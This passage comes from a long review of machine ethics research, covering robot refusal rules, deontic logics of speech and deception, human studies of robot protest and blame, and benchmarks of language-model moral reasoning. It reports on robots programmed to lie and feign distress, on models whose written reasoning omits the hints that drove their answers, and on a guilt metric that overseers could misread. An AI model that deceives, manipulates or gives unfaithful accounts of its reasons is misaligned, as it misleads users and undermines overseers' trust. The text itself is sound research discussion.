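Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, also add a separate component, but theirs works with numbers instead of reasons. Each norm has a formula for how badly an action violates it. The filter looks for an action u that stays close to the agent's proposed action while keeping violations low, by minimising

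(u − proposed action)² + η × violation

where η is the strength of the conscience. Suppose a vehicle proposes to drive at 10 metres per second where the limit is 8, and the violation is the excess speed. If η is 2, the filter chooses 9, which is still over the limit. It chooses 8 only if η is 4 or more. A weak conscience in this sense permits a smaller violation, whereas Arkin's governor would block any action that broke a prohibition.

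The main experiment simulated four agents crossing a shared space to reach separate goals, over 200 episodes:

| Filter | Time steps with a near-collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 96.4% |
| Norms for each agent alone | 17.9% | 95.8% |
| Norms for pairs of agents added | 3.1% | 92.2% |
| Norm for the whole group added | 2.4% | 91.5% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the norms for pairs of agents. An agent can obey every rule about its own conduct and still get in another's way, so a system that checks agents one at a time will miss this kind of harm. But the norm here was a minimum distance between agents, and the experiment didn't compare the filter with other methods of avoiding collisions. Batzorig and colleagues say the filter could also handle norms of fairness and privacy, but they tested neither, and a formula for fairness would be much harder to agree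 on than one for distance.

They also define "mechanical guilt" as the sum of all violations, with later ones given less weight. If each step reduces the weight by 5%, a near-collision at the hundredth step adds less than a hundredth of what the same event would add at the start. An overseer who relied on this figure could miss a system that behaved well at first and badly later.

### From simple worlds to real ones

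Teams that build their own arenas can't easily compare results, so some researchers have published shared simulators. Ethical Smart Grid, which Clément Scheirlinck, Rémy Chaput and Salima Hassas released in 2023, simulates a small electricity network. Each agent manages a building, such as a home or a school, and decides how much energy to use, store, buy, sell or give away. Researchers can plug in different learning methods and rewards, such as a reward for sharing comfort equally. They can then test two methods on the same shortage, which is a fairer comparison than testing each in a different laboratory's arena.

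Even when researchers share a simulator, its reward can still measure the wrong thing. If an agent trains on a formula for equality and researchers then grade it by the same formula, a high score shows only that it learned the formula. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, partly addresses this problem by grading the agent in some of its small worlds on a second score that the agent never sees. In one, the agent earns reward for reaching a goal quickly but loses hidden points if it pushes a box into a corner, where nobody can get it out.

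Failures in simple worlds carry over to other settings better than successes do. Robot A's dithering came from the design of its engine, so any robot that reconsiders everything twice a second could have the same problem in a hospital corridor. The successes depend more on the setting, because the tracking system gave A the exact position of everything and the engine's map of the arena was fixed in advance, so A could not have responded to a new obstacle. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, describe earlier systems as generally only "initial proofs of principle". Winfield told Elektor that a practical ethical robot was "still a long way ahead", partly because it would need accurate sensors.

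### Whether a score is a moral term

A robot that always rescued people might still not be using moral terms. A danger score of 10 predicts that somebody will fall into a hole. It doesn't represent letting her fall as wrong, and a robot designed to hurt her would need the same prediction. The competitive and aggressive robots, for example, used the ethical robot's predictions for other purposes. If the consequence engine contains a moral term, it is the rule that ranks the person's safety above the robot's. Winfield and colleagues don't claim that the robot is ethical in any sense an ethicist would accept. A comment quoted by Robohub goes slightly further, describing the robot as "capable of attending to one kind of moral consideration".

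Reward is harder to classify because it both evaluates what the agent did, as a moral term would, and moves the agent to act, as a desire would. Suppose an agent loses 5 points for breaking a promise and gains 6 for finishing early, which requires breaking it. The agent will break the promise every time, and its program treats that penalty the same way as a 5-point penalty for using fuel. People who think they ought to keep a promise may still break it for a good enough reason, but they usually think they owe the other person an explanation or an apology. A builder could raise the penalty until the agent never broke a promise, and its conduct would then look like obedience to a duty, but the agent still couldn't represent breaking a promise as wrong rather than just as a loss of points.

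Moral terms fit Arkin's governor and GRACE better, because both represent prohibitions or reasons separately from the agent's goals, and these can rule out an action however useful it is. The difference may not matter to a builder who cares only about conduct. When Elektor asked whether a robot that makes no moral judgements of its own can be called ethical, Winfield answered that being programmed to behave ethically "does not mean you are not ethical". That is fair as a description of the robot's behaviour, but a person it has knocked over may want to know why, and she could learn from a danger score of 4 only that the robot had predicted the collision.

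## Experiments on machines that refuse, explain and blame

Someone knocked over by a robot may want an apology as well as an explanation. In *Learning How to Behave*, the psychologist Malle and the roboticist Scheutz treat offering these as part of moral competence, which they divide into five elements: a set of norms, a moral vocabulary, and the abilities to judge, act and communicate using both. The vocabulary matters most for communication, because people use it to criticise others, justify their own conduct, apologise or promise to do better.

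In earlier work, the pair sorted the words such a vocabulary needs into three groups:

- words for norms and their properties, such as "fair", "honest", "obligatory" and "forbidden"
- words for violations and the people who commit them, such as "wrong", "reckless", "knowingly" and "thief"
- words for responses to violations, such as "blame", "reprimand", "excuse" and "forgive".

Deontic logic covers only part of the first group. To call an act reckless, a robot must also represent what the agent knew and intended. An apology requires more, because a robot that promises to do better is telling the truth only if something in its program will change. Malle and Scheutz judge that current robots have "at best rudimentary moral competence".

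### Checks before a refusal

Refusing an order is the kind of moral speech that engineers have developed furthest. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five questions that a robot should settle before it accepts an order to do X:

1. Does it know how to do X?
2. Is it physically able to do X?
3. Can it do X now, given its other goals?
4. Does its social role oblige it to do X for this speaker?
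5. Would doing X violate a norm?

Their program combines the last two in one rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot adopts an outcome as a goal if it is obliged to bring it about and has no permission not to. A supervisor's wish creates an obligation, except for certain goals that only an administrator can order. The robot has permission not to bring about an outcome that is unsafe, meaning that it might harm any agent, including the robot.

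In the demonstration, a person tells a small Nao robot at the edge of a surface to walk forward. The robot adopts the goal and switches on its sonar, which detects nothing to stand on. It replies, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." The person repeats the order. The robot now already believes that there is no support, so the rule keeps it from adopting the goal, and it objects that walking forward is unsafe. The person promises to catch it. The robot says "Okay" and walks forward when it is next ordered to.

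The robot gives two different reasons because a different check failed each time. After a failed check, a handwritten function looks up the relevant fact and turns it into a sentence. The reply therefore matches the program's reason in these cases, but someone has to write a new entry for each new kind of reason.

The promise to catch the robot works as an exception to the rule that stepping off an edge may cause harm. None of the printed rules tests whether the speaker is sincere, so the robot can be deceived like the machines Briggs had imagined three years earlier, which knocked down a forbidden tower of cans after the operator lied to them. The rules also don't distinguish danger to the robot from danger to a person. A rescue robot that followed them would refuse to enter a burning building to save a child, because the robot might be damaged.

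Briggs and Scheutz present these exchanges as a proof of concept and call for systematic trials. In a later review, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue that the phrasing of a refusal matters too. If a robot is ordered to hit someone and replies "I would rather not", listeners may conclude that hitting people is a matter of taste. A stern rebuke would be just as inappropriate if the person giving the order had only forgotten who owned a tower of cans.

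### From English to formulas and back

A robot that reasons in a formal logic has to translate what people say into formulas, and its verdicts back into sentences. Bello and colleagues describe the communication operators of the deontic cognitive event calculus as having parsing and generation built in. The software page of Selmer Bringsjord's group, RAIR Lab's *The Deontic Cognitive Event Calculus*, offers a parser for controlled English, a restricted form of the language. It uses Grammatical Framework, a system for writing grammars that link sentences to abstract structures. For example, "the robot believes that the patient is in pain" would become

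B(robot, now, holds(pain(patient), now))

A grammar of this kind can also produce the sentence from the formula. The page lists a second parser, for ordinary English, as "coming soon".

A literal translation can change the meaning of even a short sentence. RAIR Lab gives the example of a commander who tells a robot, "If you need the med kit, it will be at location bravo." The commander means that the kit will be at bravo whether or not the robot needs it, and uses "if" to indicate when the information will be useful. Translated word for word, the sentence means that if the robot needs the kit, the kit is at bravo. A robot that doesn't need the kit would then not know where it is, and could not direct a wounded soldier to it. If the robot found the kit somewhere else, it could also infer that it didn't need one.

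Moral advice is often phrased as a conditional about what the listener wants. Translated literally into a logical formula, "If you don't want to be rude, you ought to knock" would excuse anyone who didn't mind being rude. Current language models handle such sentences much better than a fixed grammar does, but if the translation is wrong, a proof about the formula doesn't establish anything about the original sentence.

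### Why the hearer cannot suspect a lie

The calculus has a rule for what a hearer learns from speech:

S(s, h, t, φ) ⊢ B(h, t, B(s, t, φ))

If a speaker tells a hearer something, the hearer believes that the speaker believes it, but need not believe it too. So if an operator says that the red tower is green, the robot can conclude that the operator has made a mistake.

It can't conclude that he is lying. Suppose the robot saw him write "red" on the tower's label, and so believes that he doesn't think the tower is green. Leaving out the times, the reasoning goes:

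1. B(robot, ¬B(operator, green)). The robot believes that the operator doesn't believe the tower is green.
2. S(operator, robot, green). The operator tells the robot that it is green.
3. B(robot, B(operator, green)). By the speech rule, the robot believes that he believes it.

Lines 1 and 3 give the robot contradictory beliefs. In the version of the calculus that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord print, agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs, and everything follows from a contradiction. The robot would therefore believe both that it ought to knock the tower down and that it ought not to. It couldn't resolve the contradiction by dropping its suspicion, because the same rule makes agents keep all their earlier beliefs.

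The calculus can describe the lie itself, since no rule requires speakers to believe what they say. By contrast, Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* that the standard language for communication between software agents allows an agent to assert only what it believes, so every well-formed assertion is sincere.

In *Robotic Misdirection, For Good Causes*, Fowler, Thieme and Licato added rules for deception to a related calculus. In their example, a would-be thief asks a robot guarding a laboratory for the key. The robot has the key but, to avoid a confrontation, says that it gave it to the building's secretary. Under the new rules, a hearer believes any statement consistent with his existing beliefs, so the thief believes the robot and stops asking.

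A robot following this rule could reject the claim that a red tower is green, but it would accept any lie consistent with its beliefs, such as the claim that the owner had given the tower away. Fowler and colleagues call a hearer irrational for rejecting a statement that fits its beliefs, though a guard who doubts a stranger's plausible story is only being careful. They leave the rules for failed deceptions to later work.

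A better repair is to assume that speakers are sincere unless there is evidence otherwise. *Eliminating deceptions and mistaken belief to infer conversational implicature* (Lee, 1998) describes a dialogue program that does this. Suppose David tells the program that Mark isn't here, but the program believes that he is. If it also believes that David knows Mark is here, it infers deception, meaning that David wants it to think he believes something he doesn't. If it already believed that David was misinformed, it treats the statement as an honest mistake. If it has no prior beliefs about what David believes, it can't tell which explanation is right, and Lee concedes that this is the usual situation.

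A robot can sometimes get the missing information by asking. Briggs suggests that it point out the consequence of an order ("But if I go straight, I will knock down the red tower") and wait for the reply. An honest operator will apologise and withdraw the order, but a dishonest one can lie again, so the robot is still judging speakers' trustworthiness by what they say.

### Judging the lie

A robot that can lie also needs a way to decide when lying is permissible. Icard and colleagues wrote a program that evaluates utterances under several moral theories, and ran it on a simplified version of Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which Pablo's captors want to know where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes Ramon is at his family's house, but Ramon is in the cemetery. Pablo first says "Madrid", which is false and protects Ramon. When his captors press him, he says "the cemetery", meaning to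 mislead them, and they find Ramon there and kill him.

A theory that judges acts by their expected consequences permits both lies, while one that judges by actual consequences permits only the first. The Kantian theory forbids every answer, because the duty of honesty rules out both lies and the duty not to enable a murder rules out an honest reply. Pablo therefore has no permissible option if he can't stay silent. To reach these verdicts, the program has to store Pablo's beliefs separately from the facts. However, the programmer specifies in advance whether the captors will find an answer credible, so the program doesn't model a suspicious listener.

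### Protest and rebuke

The formal work has no human participants, so it can't show how people respond when a robot objects. The two researchers behind the walking robot had tested this in *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior* (2014). They asked people to order a Nao robot to knock down towers of soda cans, including a red one that the robot had supposedly built. For half the participants, the robot protested the order to knock down the red tower and acted more distressed each time they insisted.

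In the first experiment, which had 20 participants, all ten people whose robot didn't protest had it knock down the red tower, compared with six of the ten whose robot did protest. If the protest had made no difference, there would be about a 4% chance that all four people who relented were in the protest group. This is reasonable evidence of an effect, but with so few people its size is very uncertain.

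The protest combined an objection with pleading and signs of distress, so participants may have relented out of pity. A follow-up, *When Robots Object* (2015), found that written protest could work as well as speech, which suggests the voice was not essential. The 2014 paper also warns that designers could misuse such displays. For example, a robot could feign distress to stop its owner from cancelling a subscription.

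Robots can also rebuke people for how they treat one another. In 2015 Malte Jung, Nikolas Martelaro and Pamela Hinds studied 57 teams, each with two participants and an actor who insulted a teammate or criticised the work. In some teams, a robot objected to what the actor had said. The researchers expected this to calm the teams, but after a personal insult the objection made participants more aware of the conflict. That may be a good result, since teams otherwise tended to pass over the insult, but not for a designer who wanted only harmony.

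### Questions that weaken a norm

A robot can affect people's moral views without making a moral statement. Suppose someone orders a robot to smash a laptop when there are two in the room. In many designs, the language component has to identify the object before the moral component receives the order, so the robot asks, "Do you mean the black one or the silver one?" The question suggests that the robot is willing to smash one of them, even if it would refuse once answered.

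Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams tested such questions in *Language-Capable Robots May Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (2019). The questions misled people about what the robot was willing to do and made them view the forbidden act as more permissible. The experiment doesn't show how long this change lasts. Designers can avoid the problem with little effort by having the robot check every possible meaning of an order before it asks which one the speaker intended. If all of them are forbidden, the robot can refuse without asking.

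Explicit moral advice can also influence people's judgements. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl had 767 Americans judge a trolley dilemma, in which one person could be sacrificed to save five, after reading advice from ChatGPT. The chatbot had argued for the sacrifice on some occasions and against it on others. Participants' judgements moved towards whichever advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence.

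### Blame for the same choice

In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle, Scheutz and three colleagues compared how people judge humans and robots. In two online experiments with 316 participants in total, people read about a runaway train that would kill four miners unless somebody diverted it towards one. The agent at the switch was either a human or a robot, and either diverted the train or did nothing. Participants expected the robot, more than the human, to divert the train. They blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing, and they blamed the human more for diverting the train than for doing nothing.

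A 2016 follow-up found this difference only when a picture showed a mechanical-looking robot, not a humanoid one. The largest test so far, *People's Judgments of Humans and Robots in a Classic Moral Dilemma* (Malle and colleagues, 2025), reports 13 studies with 7,670 participants, including some in Japan. It found that people apply broadly similar norms to humans and robots, which removes much of the support for the original finding that people want robots to be more utilitarian. It again found the difference in blame for doing nothing. One explanation is that people sympathise with a human facing an impossible choice but not with a robot in the same position, though the team describes its evidence for this as mixed.

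Some people decline to blame a machine at all. In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Scheutz asked people about a missile strike that would stop terrorists but put a child at risk. Only 72% of respondents were comfortable making moral judgements about an AI that made the decision, and only 51% about an autonomous drone. Average blame ratings from such studies may therefore leave out many people who think a machine is the wrong thing to blame.

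Malle and Elizabeth Phillips (2023) found that a robot's justifications after an act reduced moral criticism and preserved trust, while its explanations did not. In their terms, an explanation gives the reason for an act, and a justification also shows why that reason made the act right. For example, "I diverted the train to save four people" is an explanation, and adding "saving more lives was the more important duty" helps to justify the act.

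### Whether the words give the real reasons

All these experiments measure effects on listeners, and a false justification might reduce blame just as well as a true one. In the soda-can study, a hidden experimenter controlled the robot, so its protest did not come from any moral reasoning in the machine. The robots in the train studies existed only in a written story. The results can help a designer choose what a robot says, but they give no evidence that what it says describes how it reached its decision.

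A builder can try to design a machine so that its explanations give the actual reasons for its actions. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* proposes using the same formal arguments both to choose an action and to explain it. Its example is a care robot that receives calls from three patients. The robot isn't told what they need, since patients might otherwise exaggerate, so it has to rely on probabilities. Suppose it answers one call and finds a patient who wants water, while another patient needs resuscitation. To the second patient's family, this looks like negligence. The robot could defend its choice by citing the probabilities and a principle, but this defence would be honest only if it had actually used them to choose.

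An engineer can test whether a belief made a robot refuse by deleting that belief, just as she could test a stored desire. Take the robot that wouldn't walk off an edge, and suppose she deletes its belief that there is no support ahead just before the second order. The robot should no longer reject the order outright as unsafe. It should adopt the goal, check its sonar and give its first reason again. If it still called the order unsafe without checking, the deleted belief could not have been what stopped it. A language model usually has no single stored belief to delete, so researchers have to find less direct ways to compare its explanations with its choices.

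## Tests of moral reasoning in large language models

A large language model learns to use words such as "wrong" and "want" by predicting text, without being given definitions. If asked whether a care robot should hide a patient's tablet in her soup, a current model will probably mention consent, deception and the risk of a missed dose, and may add that it wants her to be safe. The researchers who built the logics and rule-based programs had to write a definition or a rule for each of these terms.

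Language models' fluency makes their words weaker evidence of what lies behind them. In a belief-desire-intention agent, "want" refers to an entry that an engineer can find and delete, but no programmer wrote such an entry for a language model. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn of "linguistic pareidolia", in which readers perceive a mind behind text that resembles human writing, just as people see faces in clouds. They add that some of these impressions may be correct, but that each claimed capacity needs its own evidence.

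### Where the moral content comes from

Moral content enters a model at several points. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, which includes court reports, novels, philosophy and family arguments. Developers then train it on ratings of its answers, given by people or other models, so that it becomes more likely to produce the kinds of answer that were rated highly.

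Developers also write down how they want a model to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, within boundaries OpenAI sets. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

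People write the principles in the Model Spec, as in a top-down system, but the model doesn't apply them the way a theorem prover applies axioms. The document uses "care" as an ordinary English word, without a formal definition. Training makes the model more likely to act as the document describes, and only tests can show how far it does.

### Moral directions inside a model

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for moral concepts in the numbers that a model computes as it reads. They used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Their method had four steps:

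1. They collected about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, and another set in which someone breaks only a social convention.
2. They recorded a model's internal numbers for each scenario. Subtracting the average for the other scenarios from the average for the care scenarios gave a "direction" for care.
3. They ran Reddit posts through the model and checked whether posts that people had labelled as being about care pointed further in that direction.
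4. They added some of the direction to the model's internal numbers while it answered a questionnaire, and recorded how its answers changed.

The team studied seven models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families, each before and after post-training. All seven pretrained models already distinguished the posts for all five foundations, though in the weakest cases the direction did only slightly better than chance. Post-training altered these distinctions. For example, it strengthened the distinction for care in the smaller Llama model and weakened all five in the smallest Qwen model. In 68 of 70 combinations of model version and foundation, adding the direction changed the questionnaire answers roughly in proportion to the amount added.

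The last step is the closest equivalent to deleting a robot's stored desire and seeing whether the robot still acts. It shows that the directions can influence answers, so they aren't merely correlated with moral vocabulary. But the questionnaire asked about the same five foundations, and a model that agrees more strongly with statements about care may not treat anyone better. Yu and colleagues go too far in taking the results as support for theories on which morality has several separate parts, because they sorted the scenarios into five categories before they looked for five directions.

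Language models may also have internal representations that correspond to motivational terms. In *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model*, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) identified representations that become active in situations associated with particular emotions. Their work suggests that representations of desperation can drive a model towards unethical actions. Such representations play part of the role that functionalists assign to a motive, whether or not the model feels anything.

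### Performance and competence

A model shows moral performance when it gives morally acceptable answers, and moral competence when it gives them for morally relevant reasons. In *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests measure only performance. Competence is hard to test partly because a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which they call the facsimile problem. For example, a model might advise a nurse to respect a patient's refusal of treatment because its training text contained many similar cases that ended that way. It could then give the same advice about a patient whose fever has left her confused. They also point out that moral decisions depend on many considerations that vary with context, and that a model used around the world needs a standard that accounts for moral pluralism.

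Haas and colleagues argue that how a model produces its answers matters even to someone who only wants good ones, because nobody can test every case in advance. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May works, the team considers competence the best evidence that a model will keep performing reliably at scale. Such evidence matters before anyone lets a model help allocate organs for transplant. The team proposes adversarial tests alongside tests that look for positive signs of competence.

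Researchers disagree about what tests of moral reasoning should measure. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* observes that each benchmark uses its own definition of moral competence, which leads to different conclusions. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar warn that existing evaluations may miss the kind of reasoning models need in real use.

### Ratings beside an ethicist and the public

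In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate moral advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The study measured perceived expertise, and readers who can't tell good moral advice from bad may still prefer a clear and sympathetic answer.

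Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, asked for more specific ratings. They gave 12 published moral cases to 22 members of the public and to six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers on five skills:

- picking out the morally relevant features of the case
- weighing how important each feature is
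- explaining why the features matter
- combining the reasons into an overall judgement
- recognising what further information would help.

No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any skill. GPT-4o did better on four of the five skills. Its largest advantage was in picking out relevant features, where the team's estimate implies that people would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time. The researchers made the comparison harder for the models by picking the best human answer for each case. However, the models may have seen the published cases in training.

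Kilov and colleagues also worried that the writers of published cases had already done much of the moral work by leaving out irrelevant details and keeping relevant facts, such as a patient's refusal. For a second experiment, they wrote 12 new cases that mixed relevant and irrelevant facts and avoided morally loaded words. Several models now did significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying the relevant facts. The earlier rule-based programs had the same weakness, since a person had to select the facts before the program could apply a principle to them.

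The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that today's systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human and appear to have the moral perception that earlier ones lacked. The essay recommends that readers check this by giving a capable model their own dilemmas. But people usually include only the relevant facts when they describe a dilemma, so this check would miss the failure that Kilov and colleagues found.

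### Scoring answers against philosophers' rubrics

For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had experts specify what a good answer should contain, whereas ratings depend on what readers happen to notice. The 53 experts, who had training or professional experience in moral philosophy, wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In some dilemmas a person asks for advice, and in others an AI agent has to act. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental).

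A rubric for the refused tablet might assign +3 to recognising the patient's right to refuse, +2 to asking whether she understands the risk, and −3 to recommending that someone hide the tablet in her food. An answer earns 3 points for avoiding that recommendation, so one that also recognises her right to refuse but doesn't ask whether she understands the risk earns 6 of the 8 available points, or 75%. The method doesn't require a particular verdict, so two answers with opposite conclusions can both score well.

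The team tested 14 models on 500 of the dilemmas: three versions of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, three versions of Gemini 2.5, two gpt-oss models, DeepSeek V3.1 and R1, and two Qwen3 models. They focused on the reasoning each model produced before its final answer. Another language model judged whether this reasoning met each criterion.

On average, the models satisfied 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice. They satisfied about half of the criteria for identifying relevant considerations, reasoning clearly and being helpful, and 48% of those for explaining how the considerations bear on one another. (The paper's text gives this last figure as 41.5%, but the scores listed for the 14 models average 47.9%.) Scores on *MoReBench* had almost no correlation with scores on mathematics and programming tests, and Chiu and colleagues concluded that skill in those subjects had not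 carried over fully to moral reasoning.

Several features of the test weaken this conclusion. Outsiders usually see only a summary of a closed model's reasoning, which may omit points the model considered. Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied 27% of the criteria on connecting considerations, the lowest figure of all, but it ranked first of 13 models when later researchers scored its written answers against the same rubrics. Longer texts also have more chances to meet a criterion. In several model families, the smallest model scored highest, and Chiu and colleagues suggest that small models spell out more of their reasoning.

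The paper also reports scores for human experts, which make the models' results look less poor. Eleven experts wrote moral analyses of about 500 words for 30 of the dilemmas. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the analyses intended to be of high quality averaged 0.53, and a second set arguing for the opposite conclusions averaged 0.55. If the models were scored on the same scale, trained philosophers also missed nearly half of what other philosophers had asked for.

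In a separate set of 150 dilemmas, the models had to reason within a named theory. They scored about 65% on utilitarian and Kantian reasoning, 58% on virtue ethics, and 57% on the view that moral rules are bargains self-interested people would accept. Chiu and colleagues suggest the models did better on the first two theories because academic texts discuss them more often. Virtue ethics was also the theory that builders of rule-based systems had used least.

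### Models as authors of rubrics

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, objected that people and models had done different tasks in *MoReBench*. The philosophers wrote rubrics listing everything a good analysis might mention, while the models wrote an analysis, and a good analysis leaves things out. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas instead. A judge model then checked how much of each philosopher's rubric the model's rubric contained.

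| Model | Philosophers' points in the model's rubric | Score of the model's written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar infer that the models, including the small ones, can recognise most of the considerations that philosophers do. But the small models' scores suggest that listing considerations may be too easy to reveal differences in moral knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model that can run on a good laptop, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the large models led the small ones by 15 points in their written answers but by only 3 points in rubrics. Unless the task is too easy, small models know nearly as much about morality as large ones but use that knowledge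 less well.

The second explanation is plausible because the measure rewards coverage and doesn't penalise irrelevant points. A general item such as "considers the effects on everyone involved" may also count as containing several of a philosopher's more specific ones, and the instructions for writing rubrics tell the author what kinds of points to cover. Scoring each model's rubric against the philosophers' rubric for a different dilemma would test this explanation. If the model's rubric still captured 70% or 80% of the philosophers' rubric, most of the original score would reflect generic advice. Zhu and Lazar distinguish knowing the relevant considerations, which rubric-writing shows, from organising them into a sound analysis.

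They also counted the points found only in the models' rubrics or only in the philosophers', using the 100 dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most points of their own. Eleven models' rubrics contained 5,748 points that the philosophers' lacked, and the philosophers' contained 2,542 that the models' lacked, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. But more than half of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom, framing or humility about what one knows, and many of these describe good habits of analysis, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The totals were close for consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of particular roles, at 1,448 for the models and 1,330 for the philosophers. GPT-5.4, whose rubrics had the largest lead over the philosophers', was also one of the judges that decided which points were unique.

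Finally, Zhu and Lazar checked whether the philosophers' criteria followed the instructions for *MoReBench*, which said that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include and not depend on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 classified 44% of the criteria as breaking this rule and rewrote them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. With the new wording, the average score of 13 models' written answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

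Some of the original criteria did combine too many requirements, such as raising a point and explaining its effect on the whole argument. But a more general criterion is nearly always easier to meet, so scores would have risen even if the original wording had been reasonable. With the rewritten criteria, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.9. These results may show that both models include the obvious considerations, but they can't show which one reasons better.

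Zhu and Lazar's main complaint is that low scores can come from how researchers pose the question, and it has some independent support. RIET Lab built a small benchmark in which models apply a stated moral principle to a case. Twelve frontier models did poorly, but follow-up experiments suggested that the required output format and the framing of the task accounted for much of their low scores.

### Mature reasons and the choices they accompany

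A model's reasons can cover the right considerations without explaining its choice. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) classified reasons by psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, Heinz can't afford the drug that would save his dying wife and considers stealing it. Saying that Heinz would go to prison is Stage 1 reasoning, appealing to the need for law and order is Stage 4, and arguing that a right to life outweighs property is Stage 5 or 6.

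The team tested 13 models on this dilemma and five other classic ones. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek V3.1 and R1, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3, Ministral 8B, and four Qwen3 models. A judge model placed 86% of the answers at Stages 5 and 6. About 20% of human adults reason at those stages, and about half are at Stage 4. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, made no significant difference.

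Kasat and colleagues suspect that training on feedback taught the models to talk about dignity and universal rights without the reasoning such talk normally expresses, which they call "moral ventriloquism". High-stage answers alone are poor evidence for this. People reach Kohlberg's Stage 5 late, if at all, but a language model doesn't develop as a child does and was trained on a great deal of philosophy, so there is no reason to expect its answers to resemble an average adult's. As the team acknowledges, Kohlberg's highest stages also resemble what developers reward, so the finding may be partly circular.

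They also treat each model's staying at about the same stage across all six dilemmas as a sign of rigidity. But two answers at the same stage can differ completely in content. A committed Kantian, for example, would score alike on theft and on broken promises while still recognizing the difference between them.

The team's evidence about choices is more relevant to competence. Reasons and choices matched for most models, but some gave high-stage reasons for choices that the team associated with lower stages. This mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large models trained for reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B. However, Kohlberg assigned stages to reasons, not choices, because people can give reasons from most stages either for or against Heinz stealing the drug. A model that appeals to universal principles and then tells Heinz to obey the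 law may be applying those principles strictly, so the mismatch is not necessarily a contradiction.

Researchers get clearer results when they control what causes an answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and gave plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. Most of these questions weren't moral ones, but the same method would show whether a model's stated reason for its choice in a moral dilemma had left out something that affected the choice,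 which a comparison of stages can't show.

### Details that should not matter

An irrelevant detail can serve as a planted cause of this kind. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short descriptions of pleasant, neutral or unpleasant experiences before moral questions. A model might read about a foul smell and then choose whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. Psychologists have reported similar effects in people, who seem to help strangers more readily near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less readily near a noisy lawnmower.

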